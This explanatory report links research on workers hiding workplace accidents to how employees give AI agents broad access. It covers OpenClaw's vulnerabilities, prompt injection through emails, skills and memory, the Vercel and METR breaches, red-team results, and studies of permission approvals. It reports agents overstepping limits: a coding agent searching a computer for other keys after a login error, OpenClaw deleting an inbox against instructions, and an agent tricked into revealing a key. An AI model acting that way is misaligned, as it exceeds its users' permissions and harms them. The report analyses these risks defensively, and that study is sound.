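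In an average month, 0.75% of these workers lost their job. The chance was 0.15 percentage points, or about a fifth, higher for workers who had reported an accident in the previous 12 months. Over a year, that would mean about 10.3% losing their job instead of 8.6%. The comparison allowed for lasting differences between workers and between firms, so a few accident-prone workers or badly run factories cannot explain the increase.

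It is still hard to say that reporting caused the job losses. The records contain no unreported accidents, so the study could not compare people who reported an injury with people who had the same injury and hid it. A worker with a bad back may get less done, and the employer may be reacting to that rather than to the report. The study also counted as fired everyone who went from a job into unemployment or out of the labour force, which would include some people who left because they were hurt.

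Only moderate accidents raised the risk of job loss. If the injuries themselves were causing job losses, severe accidents should have raised the risk most. Boone and colleagues classed an accident as severe if it led to a hospital stay, a disability pension or death. But legal protection could have offset the effect of severe injuries. Austrian law makes it harder to dismiss workers who permanently lose at least half of their capacity to work, and more than half of the severe accidents caused some permanent disability.

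The Austrian study also tested whether workers report fewer accidents when dismissals look likely. It used each firm's current rate of job losses as a sign of what its workers expected. When that rate rose by one standard deviation (about 1.9 percentage points, against a monthly average of 1.3%), the chance that a worker reported a moderate accident fell by 2.1%, or about two reports in every hundred.

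That is a small effect, although many of these injuries would have been hard to hide. The average moderate accident kept the worker at home for 12.5 days, and Austrian law requires a report of any accident that keeps someone off work for more than three days. Workers may hide small cuts and sprains more often.

Boone and colleagues found no significant effect on severe accidents, and they treat the contrast with moderate accidents as strong support for the idea that workers were hiding the moderate ones. But there were fewer than 4,000 severe accidents, so the estimate is very imprecise. It amounts to a fall of about 2%, almost the same as for moderate accidents. That fall could easily be due to chance, but the data do not show that the effect on severe accidents was any different.

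Workers may simply have fewer accidents during layoffs, because a firm that cuts jobs when orders fall also has less work for the remaining staff to do. The study controlled for regional unemployment and the time of year, but not for how busy each factory was. It gives stronger evidence that reporting an accident comes before job loss than that workers respond by keeping quiet about accidents.

### Temporary and permanent workers

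Temporary workers would seem to have the most to fear from reporting an accident. In Italy, an employer can let a temporary worker go by waiting for the contract to end, but dismissing a permanent worker can cost more than 20 months' wages if a court finds the dismissal unfair.

Picchio and van Ours (2016), in *Temporary Jobs and the Severity of Workplace Accidents*, looked for signs that temporary workers hide accidents in Italian insurance records from 2009 to 2013. The records include only reported accidents, but if temporary workers hide small injuries, the injuries they do report will be more serious on average. Full-time temporary workers took almost 15% longer to recover from reported accidents than full-time permanent workers. This could be a sign of hiding, but employers might also be giving temporary workers more dangerous jobs.

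To separate these explanations, Picchio and van Ours used accidents on the way to and from work, which the Italian insurer compensates as if they had happened at work. Temporary and permanent workers travel on the same roads, so their commuting injuries should be about equally serious. If temporary workers' reported commuting injuries are more serious, they are probably not reporting the minor ones. After the researchers subtracted this difference, most of the gap in workplace injuries disappeared. The rest may be due to temporary workers doing more dangerous work.

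The method assumes that people are equally willing to report both kinds of accident. A temporary worker might be more willing to report being hit by a car than dropping a box, because the car accident does not make them look careless at work. In that case, the method would underestimate how much they hide. Palali and van Ours also compared workplace and commuting accidents, using data from Italy and Spain, and concluded that temporary workers were likely to under-report.

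However, *Moderating effects of contingent work on the relationship between job insecurity* (Probst, Petitta and colleagues, 2018), a survey of 1,228 Italian employees, found that among those who felt insecure, contingent workers (people without a permanent job) reported their accidents more accurately than permanent staff did. They did so even though they knew less about safety and followed the rules less.

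One possible reason is that a clean record matters less to someone whose contract is about to end, while a permanent employee who fears redundancy still has a position to protect. This would fit the model of Boone and van Ours, in which workers keep quiet to improve their chances of staying. It would not explain why temporary workers seem, from the insurance records, to hide more accidents. Those workers may be hoping for a renewal, but neither study separates people who expect to leave from people who hope to stay.

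### What a hidden accident costs the employer

Boone and colleagues (2011) give the example of a nurse who strains her back when a patient she is lifting out of bed loses his balance. If she reports the injury, the hospital can fit a device to the beds or tell her to get help with lifting. If she doesn't, the hospital won't investigate or change the beds, and she or a colleague who uses them may be hurt the same way.

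Their model assumes that the firm pays for this kind of prevention only after it learns of an accident. The model predicts that when dismissals are likely, workers keep quiet and the firm spends too little on safety. When jobs are very secure, it predicts some waste, because workers report every accident and the firm pays for improvements that cost more than they are worth.

Evidence from Italy suggests that workers normally leave some injuries unreported. *Silent Alarms* (Angei, 2025) compared industries in provinces where a worker had just died with industries and provinces where nobody had. Reports of non-severe injuries rose by about 4.3% in the week of the death and 6.1% in the week after, and the increase was larger where more workers belonged to a union. Work is unlikely to have become more dangerous in those two weeks, so workers were probably reporting injuries they would otherwise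 have kept to themselves. They may have stayed silent before because they feared dismissal, but many may have thought the injuries too trivial to mention.

Unreported accidents also make the safety record look better than it is. A manager who sees reported accidents fall during layoffs might conclude that the remaining staff are coping well, and cut more jobs or postpone repairs. Boone and van Ours advise safety auditors to encourage workers to report minor accidents when unemployment is high, which is when the official figures are likely to look most reassuring.

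## How much access do workers give AI agents, and what has gone wrong?

The accident studies can't show what workers do with AI agents. Surveys, usage logs, experiments and reports of security breaches provide more direct evidence, but they rarely record whether the people involved feared for their jobs.

### Four ways to connect an agent

An employee can often connect an agent to company systems without asking an administrator. The four common ways to do this differ in what the agent can access and who can find out that it is connected.

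| Route | What the agent can reach | Who can see it | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent screen that links a cloud account | Whatever the employee agreed to, such as all mail and files | The employee and the company's administrator, if they look | Either of them |
| Saved browser session | Every site where the employee is logged in | The employee; to an administrator it looks like the employee's own activity | The employee, by logging out, or an administrator, by ending the session |
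| API key (a string that a program presents instead of a password) | Whatever the key opens, from one paid service to a customer database | Whoever manages the account can see the key's use, but may not know who has copies | Whoever manages the account |
| Software on the employee's computer | Any file or program the employee can open | The employee; the company only if it monitors the computer | The employee, or whoever manages the computer |

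When an employee signs up for an online agent with a work Google account, Google shows a consent screen listing the permissions the agent's maker requests, which takes seconds to approve. If the employee agrees, Google issues tokens that the maker's software uses instead of a password. Agarwal (2026) explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* that the maker stores these tokens on its own servers. The agent can therefore keep working while the employee's laptop is off, but anyone who steals the tokens can also use them without the employee's password.

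Google gives administrators a page for managing such apps, and OX Security recommends checking it. An administrator who never does may not know that a connection exists.

API keys are easy to copy into a settings file or an online service, and each copy can be stolen. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that a breach at OpenCode, a coding-agent service, may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of its users. Cancelling a key disables every copy, but someone first has to realise it has leaked.

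An agent may also use access that the employee has forgotten about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching the computer's settings for other keys instead of asking for permission. Anthropic adapted the example from its log of incidents with Claude Code, its coding agent. If the purchasing employee once saved a colleague's password in a text file, an agent on that laptop could find and use it.

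### OpenClaw

OpenClaw can combine all four routes. It began as a hobby project and came out in November 2025. A user installs it on a computer and sends it instructions through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Slack. It has no model of its own, so it usually sends the user's messages, along with any files or emails it needs, to an outside model such as Claude or GPT. An employee could therefore pass confidential documents to another company without realising it.

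OpenClaw can work without access to everything, but broad access is much of its appeal. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as most useful when it can manage the owner's inbox and calendar, run programs, browse the web and use the owner's chat apps. By default, it can open any file that the person who installed it can open, according to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The user can restrict this by turning on sandboxing, which confines a program to a limited part of the computer.

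The files OpenClaw can reach include the API keys, tokens and session data it stores. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) warns that an attacker who gets past the first defences can collect plain-text credentials in bulk and pose as their owner. Some users have made this easier by leaving OpenClaw's control page open to the internet. Krebs on Security reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, said on X that a badly configured page reveals every credential the agent uses. A quick search found hundreds of exposed servers.

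By late April 2026 the database OpenCVE listed more than 400 known vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, IMDA reports. Over 100 were rated high severity and over 10 were rated critical, meaning that a remote attacker could easily take full control. One flaw in early versions allowed an attacker to steal data and credentials after a single click, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026). Many people look for flaws in popular open-source programs, so the total is a poor guide to how OpenClaw compares with less examined agents. OpenClaw's developers have fixed many of the vulnerabilities and had released more than 100 updates by the end of April. But if an employee has installed the program privately, the IT department won't know to update it.

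Add-ons are another risk. Users can download "skills", files with instructions for a task, from a public marketplace called ClawHub. The security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills there on 1 February 2026 and 824 two weeks later.

Even an up-to-date copy of OpenClaw with no add-ons can follow instructions hidden in an email or a web page. The programmer Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. An agent that answers suppliers' emails has all three. IMDA adds that OpenClaw keeps a long-term memory, so a planted instruction can survive a restart and take effect weeks later. In IMDA's hypothetical example, two notes that each look like sensible office advice together lead the agent to copy financial data outside the company.

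How easily an attacker can redirect an agent depends a lot on the model. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had hired, ran 72 such attacks ten times each on coding agents that could use a browser. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automatic checks switched on. About 6% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own checks, and 19% without them. Anthropic sells one of the products compared, and the tests did not cover OpenClaw. But the results suggest that an employee's choice of model and settings could matter as much as the choice of agent, and an employee working alone may have little idea which ones are safe.

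An agent can do damage without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting the messages in her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She had relied on an instruction while the agent was still able to delete messages. If a specialist in AI safety can make this mistake, a hurried buyer in a purchasing department probably can too.

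### How common are unapproved connections?

Surveys suggest that unapproved use is very common, at least for AI tools in general. BlackFog (2026), a security company, paid Sapio Research to survey 1,000 employees in the UK and 1,000 in the US in November 2025, all at companies with more than 500 staff. It found that 49% used AI tools at work that their employer hadn't approved, and 51% had connected AI tools to other work systems or apps without the IT department's approval.

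If both percentages cover the same 2,000 people, some employees who used only approved tools must have connected them without permission.

BlackFog sells protection against data theft, so alarming results help its business. The survey's question about connections also covers much more than agents. An employee could answer yes after linking a meeting transcriber to a calendar or after giving an agent access to a whole mailbox. OpenClaw came out in the month of the survey, so the answers can hardly reflect its spread.

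In the survey, 60% agreed that using unapproved tools was worth the risk if it helped them work faster or meet deadlines, and 21% thought their employer would overlook it as long as the work was done on time. Presidents and top executives were the most likely to think speed mattered more than privacy or security (69%, compared with 37% of administrative staff). Since administrative staff are usually easier to replace, this may suggest that fear of replacement isn't the main reason people take risks with AI. The evidence is limited, though, because executives can fear for their jobs too, the answers are about attitudes, and the survey didn't report on job insecurity.

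For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 energy, water and communications organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. All but one of the organisations had shadow AI, and the exception had blocked unapproved tools early. One interviewee estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it, and others said the users included administrators with elevated permissions.

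However, the interviewees described people typing into public chatbots, and the researchers found no evidence of agents. Agents may arrive late in these tightly regulated organisations, and managers may not know about an agent running on someone's laptop. The interviews confirm that shadow AI is widespread but provide no evidence that unapproved agents were equally widespread in early 2026.

Searching computers for agents would avoid relying on what people admit or notice, but the employee may not have installed the agent. Krebs on Security describes an attack on the coding assistant Cline that put OpenClaw, with full access, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. A company that finds OpenClaw on a laptop should check how it got there before blaming anyone.

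### Do people read permission requests?

Many agents ask the user for permission before doing anything risky, which should limit the harm from excessive access. The best data on how people respond come from Anthropic's logs of Claude Code, where users approved 93% of requests in an earlier count and 97% in figures published in August 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

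Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, though the gap may be partly because people disagree with a plan more often than with a routine command. Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had none of their own work at risk, so people at work may be more careful. Anthropic ran the study to support its auto mode product, in which a second model reviews the agent's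 actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. In August Anthropic began making it the default on several plans, so the logs partly describe a way of working that is disappearing from Claude Code.

People without a programming background also approve many actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated agent that handled tasks such as email, files and payments. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task it was given. One group approved or rejected each action, a model decided for the second, and the third set rules in advance (always allow, always ask or never allow).

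The people who wrote rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who judged each action separately, even though they wrote the rules before the agent was waiting for an answer. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. The purchasing employee might likewise tell an agent to ask before it sends anything, and then approve every request.

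*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had told the agent to act without asking for approval. In 31, the agent's request for approval didn't give the user enough information to judge it. For instance, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not what it will do to the user's files.

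In a user study reported in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), participants gave agents too much access overall but were less willing to grant permissions when the agent made mistakes. An agent that has worked well for months may therefore end up with the most access and the least supervision.

Most people in these studies approved nearly everything, so fear of losing a job could raise the approval rate only slightly. None of the studies tested whether it does. If fear has an effect, it is more likely to influence whether workers connect an agent at all, and what they connect it to.

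### The Vercel breach

The clearest case in which access granted by one employee led to a loss involves Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps. In June 2025 a smaller company, Context.ai, released agents for building presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel's Google settings apparently let the employee do this.

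In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, warned one customer and shut the product down. It didn't yet know that the intruder had probably stolen users' tokens.

The attacker used one of those tokens to take over a Vercel employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there got into the company's internal systems (Vercel, 2026). There the attacker decrypted some customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs and which often include passwords and API keys. Vercel lets customers mark these settings as sensitive so that nobody can read them back, but customers hadn't marked the ones the attacker got.

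It is unclear who first noticed the breach. Trend Micro's timeline includes a Vercel customer's report that OpenAI warned them on April 10 about a leaked key, but the customer's account is the only evidence for this. Vercel announced the breach on April 19. Context.ai says it learned of the stolen tokens about a month after it dealt with the intruder, partly from information Vercel gave it.

Neither company's statement gives the cost of the breach. Vercel says the breach affected a limited subset of customers, plus a small number it found later. These customers had to replace their keys and passwords. Vercel brought in Google's Mandiant and other security firms, and did not close the incident until October 16. Someone also claimed to be selling Vercel's data, but Trend Micro lists the claim as unverified.

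The harm came from the access the employee had granted, which someone else stole and used. The agents don't seem to have done anything wrong. If the employee had granted access to only a single folder of presentations, the theft would probably have been much less useful. But the employee was only one of several causes, since Context.ai failed to protect the tokens and Vercel could have blocked such broad grants in advance. Each company's account emphasizes the other's mistakes, so neither is a neutral source on who was most to blame.

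Neither company explains why the employee signed up. The employee may have feared falling behind, or may have wanted to finish some slides. The breach shows how much harm one grant of access can do, but it is not evidence that job insecurity leads people to grant access.

### A key on a personal server

The second case, at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, led to a loss that can be measured in money. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server that held an API key for METR's account with an AI developer. The researcher had put the server behind a Google login. METR (2026) reports that AI had written much of the app and that a flaw in it silently switched the login off, which left the server open to the internet for several days.

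An attacker found it, got one of the agents to reveal the key, and used that key for three weeks. The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000, but the developer had given METR the credits for free.

METR itself eventually noticed the extra use, when it realised that none of its evaluations could explain it. Staff didn't notice sooner because they were used to heavy use and strange error messages, and because the credits were free, so there was no budget to run out. A company paying for its credits might have noticed sooner from the bill, but it would have lost money.

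Restricted access limited the damage somewhat. The researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data, and the key worked only with public models, so the attacker could steal computing time but apparently no secrets. METR doesn't say why the researcher used a personal server. It clarified its rules on keeping METR credentials on outside machines only after the incident, so the researcher may not have known this was a problem.

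### How much harm has anyone measured?

Two breaches are too few to estimate how often granting such access leads to harm, and much of the other evidence concerns potential harm. A vulnerability's severity rating, for example, describes what an attacker could do with the flaw, whether or not anyone has used it.

User reports are closer to real experience. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026 and found 162 that described a concrete security concern. They added 180 issues from the project's GitHub page, where its developers track problems. Across both sources they identified 521 examples of 59 kinds of weakness, most often poor access control, exposed data, injection and unsafe execution of commands. They treat these as concerns people raised, not as confirmed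 attacks. Fewer than 1% of the posts qualified, but that figure doesn't measure how often users are harmed, because people who post about OpenClaw are not a random sample of its users.

Anthropic had a model grade how harmful agents' actions were in real coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate across all sessions should be far lower, because this sample included only flagged ones.

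The CSIRO interviews come closest to a count of incidents across organisations, and they found no major ones. That is mildly reassuring about chatbots, but it doesn't rule out a fairly high rate. If 10% of such organisations had suffered a major incident, a random sample of 27 would include none of them about 6% of the time. Smaller incidents are even harder to count this way because the interviewees were executives and managers, and employees may not have told them about near misses.

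## How could fear of replacement lead a worker to give an agent too much access?

Giving an agent broad access usually saves time immediately, while any harm is uncertain and may come much later. A worker who fears replacement might accept that risk, but only if they think working faster will help them keep their job. If they think a security mistake would get them fired, they have a reason to limit the agent's access instead. There is little direct evidence on how employees weigh these risks and benefits when they set up an agent, so the argument has to start from their incentives.

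### A model of the choice

The purchasing employee could give the agent narrow or broad access. With narrow access, the agent reads supplier emails and one folder of contracts, and saves draft replies. The employee has to ask the IT department for a separate account and send every reply by hand. With broad access, the agent uses the employee's whole account from the first evening and sends the replies itself.

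A simple model can show when a worker would prefer broad access. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and does not come from the research literature. Broad access pays for the worker if

V × [k<sub>b</sub>(1 − pq) − k<sub>n</sub>] > c

where

- V is what losing the job would cost the worker
- k<sub>b</sub> is the chance of keeping the job with broad access, before any incident
- k<sub>n</sub> is the chance of keeping it with narrow access
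- p is the chance that broad access leads to an incident, such as a leak
- q is the chance that the employer traces the incident to the worker
- c is any personal cost of giving broad access, such as guilt or worry

The model assumes that a worker loses their job if the employer traces an incident to them, and that narrow access never causes an incident.

Suppose p is 5% and q is 40%, so the chance that an incident happens and the employer traces it is 2%. Before counting that risk, an insecure worker has an 80% chance of keeping the job with narrow access and an 88% chance with broad access, because the faster agent makes them look more productive. The risk lowers the 88% to 86.2%, which is still better than 80%. A secure worker starts at 98% with either kind of access, so broad access only lowers their chance, to 96.0%.

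| Chance of keeping the job | Narrow access | Broad access | Broad access, if the employer audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure worker | 80% | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| Secure worker | 98% | 96.0% | 76.8% |

The last column shows the case where the employer checks what agents can reach and dismisses one in five of the workers who gave them too much access. The insecure worker would then prefer narrow access.

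The insecure worker gains from broad access because working faster improves their chances of keeping the job. But an employee who expects the company to close the whole department might put their chances at 40% however fast they work. Broad access would lower that to 39.2%, so this employee has no job-related reason to choose it, despite having more to fear.

The choice also depends on how much losing the job would cost the worker. Suppose the insecure worker would pay $2,000 to avoid exposing suppliers' data. If losing the job would cost them $20,000, the extra 6.2 percentage points are worth about $1,250, and they choose narrow access. If they have a mortgage and few other prospects, losing the job might cost them $50,000. The same improvement is then worth about $3,100, and they choose broad access.

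For some workers c is negative, because broad access takes less effort. A secure worker with $50,000 at stake loses about $980 in expected value by choosing broad access, but might accept that loss to avoid dealing with the IT department. The model therefore doesn't imply that secure workers are careful. Convenience alone could explain a lot of excessive access, as it seems to explain a lot of shadow AI.

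### Who pays for an incident?

If an incident would cost the employer $500,000, a 5% chance of one has an expected cost of $25,000. The worker bears little of this. The insecure worker with $50,000 at stake faces an expected loss of about $880 from the risk of losing the job over an incident. They would expose the employer to an expected loss of $25,000 to gain about $3,100 themselves.

Economists call this moral hazard, which means people take more risk when someone else bears the consequences. Broad access isn't necessarily a mistake for the company. If the agent produced extra work worth $40,000, the employer might accept the risk too. But the employer can't make that decision if it doesn't know about the agent.

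Punishing workers after an incident does little to change the choice in this example because incidents are rare. Even if the employer traced every incident, the insecure worker would have an 83.6% chance of keeping the job with broad access, compared with 80% without it. An audit has more effect because it can find excessive access even when nothing has gone wrong. The employer would need to dismiss only about 7% of the workers who exceeded their access, rather than one in five, to remove the advantage.

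That figure assumes that workers don't respond by hiding their agents better. It also leaves out how frequent dismissals would affect everyone else's sense of security.

Once the employer audits access, workers with more to lose are more careful. Broad access would leave the insecure worker with $20,000 to lose about $2,200 worse off, and the one with $50,000 to lose about $5,500 worse off. People who fear losing their job tend to do whatever they think will keep it, so the effect of fear on access depends on what the employer rewards and punishes. Probst explained the difference between the poultry plants and the glass factory in much the same way, although she framed it in terms of safety climate.

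### Would a frightened worker take the risk?

Shoss found that people who fear for their jobs avoid risk. This seems to count against the model, in which the frightened worker chooses the option that could cause a data leak.

Even a cautious person might choose broad access. The model has only two outcomes, keeping the job and losing it, so someone who hates risk and someone who enjoys it would both choose the option with the better chance of keeping the job, which for the insecure worker is broad access.

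A worker has more reason to be cautious if being fired over a leak is worse than being laid off. A fired worker might lose severance pay and get a bad reference. With the numbers above, being fired would have to be about four and a half times as bad as a layoff before the insecure worker preferred narrow access. That is possible in a regulated profession, where a leak could end a career, but it seems high for most office jobs.

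The model is about what workers believe, and they don't know the real probabilities. Most have had little chance to learn how often agents cause harm. Someone who has just read about a breach might think broad access carries a 10% chance of getting caught in an incident, instead of 2%, which would be enough to put them off. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection might think the risk is zero.

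### Do people expect the safe worker to keep the job?

The insecure worker in the example believes that managers will value speed over caution. A laboratory experiment by Probst and Brubaker (2007), in *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisory Layoff Decisions*, suggests that people tend to believe this. Its 57 participants acted as supervisors and recommended layoffs among four subordinates. The researchers varied how safely and productively the subordinates worked, and whether the company emphasised safety or production.

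The participants' own recommendations depended on what the company said it valued, but their predictions of upper management's final decision did not. They expected management to lay off safe workers more than productive ones even when the company said that safety came first.

The experiment was small and concerned workplace safety rather than access to data. It involved no real upper management, so it doesn't show whether the participants' predictions were right. Their predictions are still relevant because employees have to guess too. If employees expect what the participants expected, a policy of putting security first may not change what they do when layoffs are close.

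### AI in performance reviews

Since late 2025, some employers have judged staff partly on their use of AI. In November 2025 Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, told employees that their reviews would cover "AI-driven impact" from 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *‘Core priority’* (2025). The company promised to reward exceptional results. People Matters' *Meta warns employees* adds that staff would have to show how AI improved their results, increased their output or sped up delivery, and that this would influence promotions and pay. Abdullahi's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that the policy was fully active by February 2026.

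Meta has also moved to reviewing staff and paying bonuses twice a year, Fortune (2026) reported in January. Frequent reviews could make workers more tempted to give agents broad access, because the extra output counts toward a review within months while the harm may take longer to appear. Context.ai found its intruder about nine months after it released the agents that the Vercel employee had connected, and a worker on Meta's schedule would have had at least one review in that time.

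The cybersecurity company Mimecast takes a different approach, which Stoller (2026) describes in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*. Its managers consider AI in performance reviews, and about half of its employees have set themselves goals such as earning a certificate in AI or learning to build a team of agents by the end of the year. Tim Seamans, the vice president in charge, says that Mimecast rewards people for the value they create, not for how much they use AI or how much time it saves them.

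An employee at Mimecast could still reasonably think that their AI use affects how they are judged. Software agents send managers regular reports on each person's AI use and identify "champions" for managers to praise on team calls. Part of each bonus depends on company targets that don't formally require AI, but that Seamans calls "almost unachievable" without rethinking work around it. Employees who don't think this way would tend to be rated as under-delivering.

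None of the goals Seamans describes is about limiting an agent's access, though a security company may well have separate rules on that. An employee who wants a good rating gets credit for building a team of agents but may get none for restricting what those agents can access.

These reports are about ratings, pay and promotion, and don't show that anyone lost a job for refusing to use AI. But a poor rating could affect whom a company lays off. Workers with insecure jobs have more reason to worry about that, so the same review policy could affect them differently from workers with secure jobs.

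Bonuses and promotions also tempt workers who don't fear for their jobs to give agents too much access. If a company starts reviewing workers on their AI use in the same year as layoffs, and its staff then connect more agents, either the reviews or the layoffs could be the cause.

### Usage targets at Amazon and Meta

Reviews like Meta's at least consider results, whereas a usage target rewards using AI whether or not it achieves anything. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and in 2026 it began tracking their token consumption on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. These tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes, not login tokens like those stolen from Context.ai.

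Some Amazon employees automated non-essential tasks to show managers that they were using AI, according to *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026), a Financial Times story carried by Ars Technica. Some of them used MeshClaw, which lets staff create agents that connect to workplace software. The Decoder reports that these agents can sort email, interact with Slack and trigger the deployment of new software.

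Amazon employees' use of MeshClaw is the closest real case to the behaviour in the model, because they used agents more than their work required to impress managers. But MeshClaw is Amazon's own tool, so they weren't using shadow AI. It is also unclear from the reports whether the people running needless tasks gave their agents more access than other users did, or whether they feared losing their jobs. One employee spoke of "so much pressure to use these tools", which could refer to fear of dismissal or just to an insistent manager.

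Needless tasks can increase risk even if the agent's access stays the same. Each extra task is another chance for the agent to make a mistake or read a malicious message. If a worker doubled the number of tasks, and each carried the same independent risk, the model's 5% chance of an incident would rise to nearly 10%. The insecure worker would still have an 84.6% chance of keeping the job, so the added risk alone wouldn't deter them.

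Amazon told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching the counts anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Like the participants in Probst and Brubaker's experiment, they doubted that managers would follow the company's stated policy.

Some employees apparently also worried about security. AI Directory's summary of the same Financial Times story mentions staff who were concerned about giving an agent permission to act on their behalf. Amazon said MeshClaw supports safe and responsible use of AI. It is unclear whether these employees used the tool less or used it despite their concerns.

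An employee at Meta, rather than management, built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which ranked about 85,000 workers by how many tokens they used. Together they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of roughly 700 million each. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, publicly supported heavy use. He said his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. Neither Bosworth nor Mark Zuckerberg ranked in the top 250.

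Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that people will use a resource more if they think doing so will help them succeed. Economists call the wider problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. But Luria also thinks most people won't change how they work without some incentive, so he wouldn't expect much adoption at a company that removed every target.

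Meta's leaderboard came down after the news site The Information reported on it. Amazon closed an employee-built one called KiroRank on May 29, and told Fortune (2026) that it had been in a test phase and only some employees had used it. Amazon said it measures token use to understand costs and efficiency, and discourages using it to judge developers' productivity. The pressure to run needless tasks may therefore have eased since the spring, although the weekly target is separate from the leaderboards.

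### Managers who watch through AI

AI also makes it easier for managers to measure staff. *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews that three Anthropic economists held at 58 US companies that use Claude. *Can My Boss See This?* (Heil, 2026) quotes passages from it in which an operations supervisor describes starting each day with an AI report on the speed and error rate of everyone in a 12-person team. If someone slowed down, the supervisor could ask them what had happened in that hour. At another company, an agent scored customer service conversations on dozens of measures and sent the results to a managers' dashboard.

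One executive worried about a "panopticon effect", named after a prison design in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them. This was an executive's view of how workers might feel, which is weaker evidence than workers saying they feel watched. Heil, who teaches people to use Microsoft's Copilot assistant, often hears participants ask whether their boss can see what they do with it. Anthropic's interviewees came from its own customers and were not a random sample, so neither source shows how common the feeling is.

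Workers whose speed is closely measured should find broad access more appealing. If a supervisor questions every slow hour, an agent that sends emails without waiting for approval has an obvious advantage. But this supervisor also tracked errors, so a worker in the team would have a reason to check an agent's output, at least where mistakes show up in the report. Excessive access wouldn't show up there, because an agent that can open the whole shared drive may do the task just as accurately as one that can open a single folder.

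Managers could also find excessive access by monitoring which accounts an agent connects to. In the model, that would work like the audit and make broad access less attractive. Whether a worker who feels watched becomes more careful depends on what they think the manager is looking at.

Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about Anthropic's study, reports that two thirds of the companies studied had reduced hiring, but only two companies had eliminated jobs through AI automation and dismissed the people in them. Some employees were still afraid. One operations manager woke at three in the morning worrying about her career and asked Claude how to stand out so that AI couldn't take over all of her work.

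The same article says that, among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, and 1% gave them more rest. If these figures are typical, workers get few direct rewards from using AI well, and most of what they stand to gain may be in job security, pay or promotion. An executive at one company, however, found that staff didn't want to reveal how much time AI saved them because they hoped to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs.

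### Does fear make people adopt AI?

Some executives seem to want their staff to be a little afraid. Zillman writes that chief executives link layoffs to AI partly because they expect this to motivate the remaining employees to adopt the technology. Some also blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, to impress investors, and their employees hear this too. In a global survey by the consulting firm Mercer that Zillman cites, employees' concern about losing their job to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40% in 2026.

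De Witte calls it "dangerous" to believe that frightened employees will work harder to keep their jobs. He says there is "massive empirical evidence" that insecurity lowers performance. He argues that employees put less effort into their work when they stop expecting good work to bring security or advancement.

He challenges the assumption that insecure workers think speed will help. A worker who no longer believes that performance matters, like the employee who expects the whole department to close, expects the same chance of keeping the job whether or not they work faster, so giving an agent broad access brings them risk and no benefit.

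Pooled studies of job insecurity suggest that De Witte is probably right about performance on average. But executives who hope employees will adopt AI don't necessarily care about good work, and fear could lead people to use AI more while doing their jobs worse. For example, the Amazon employees who ran needless tasks raised their usage without getting anything useful done.

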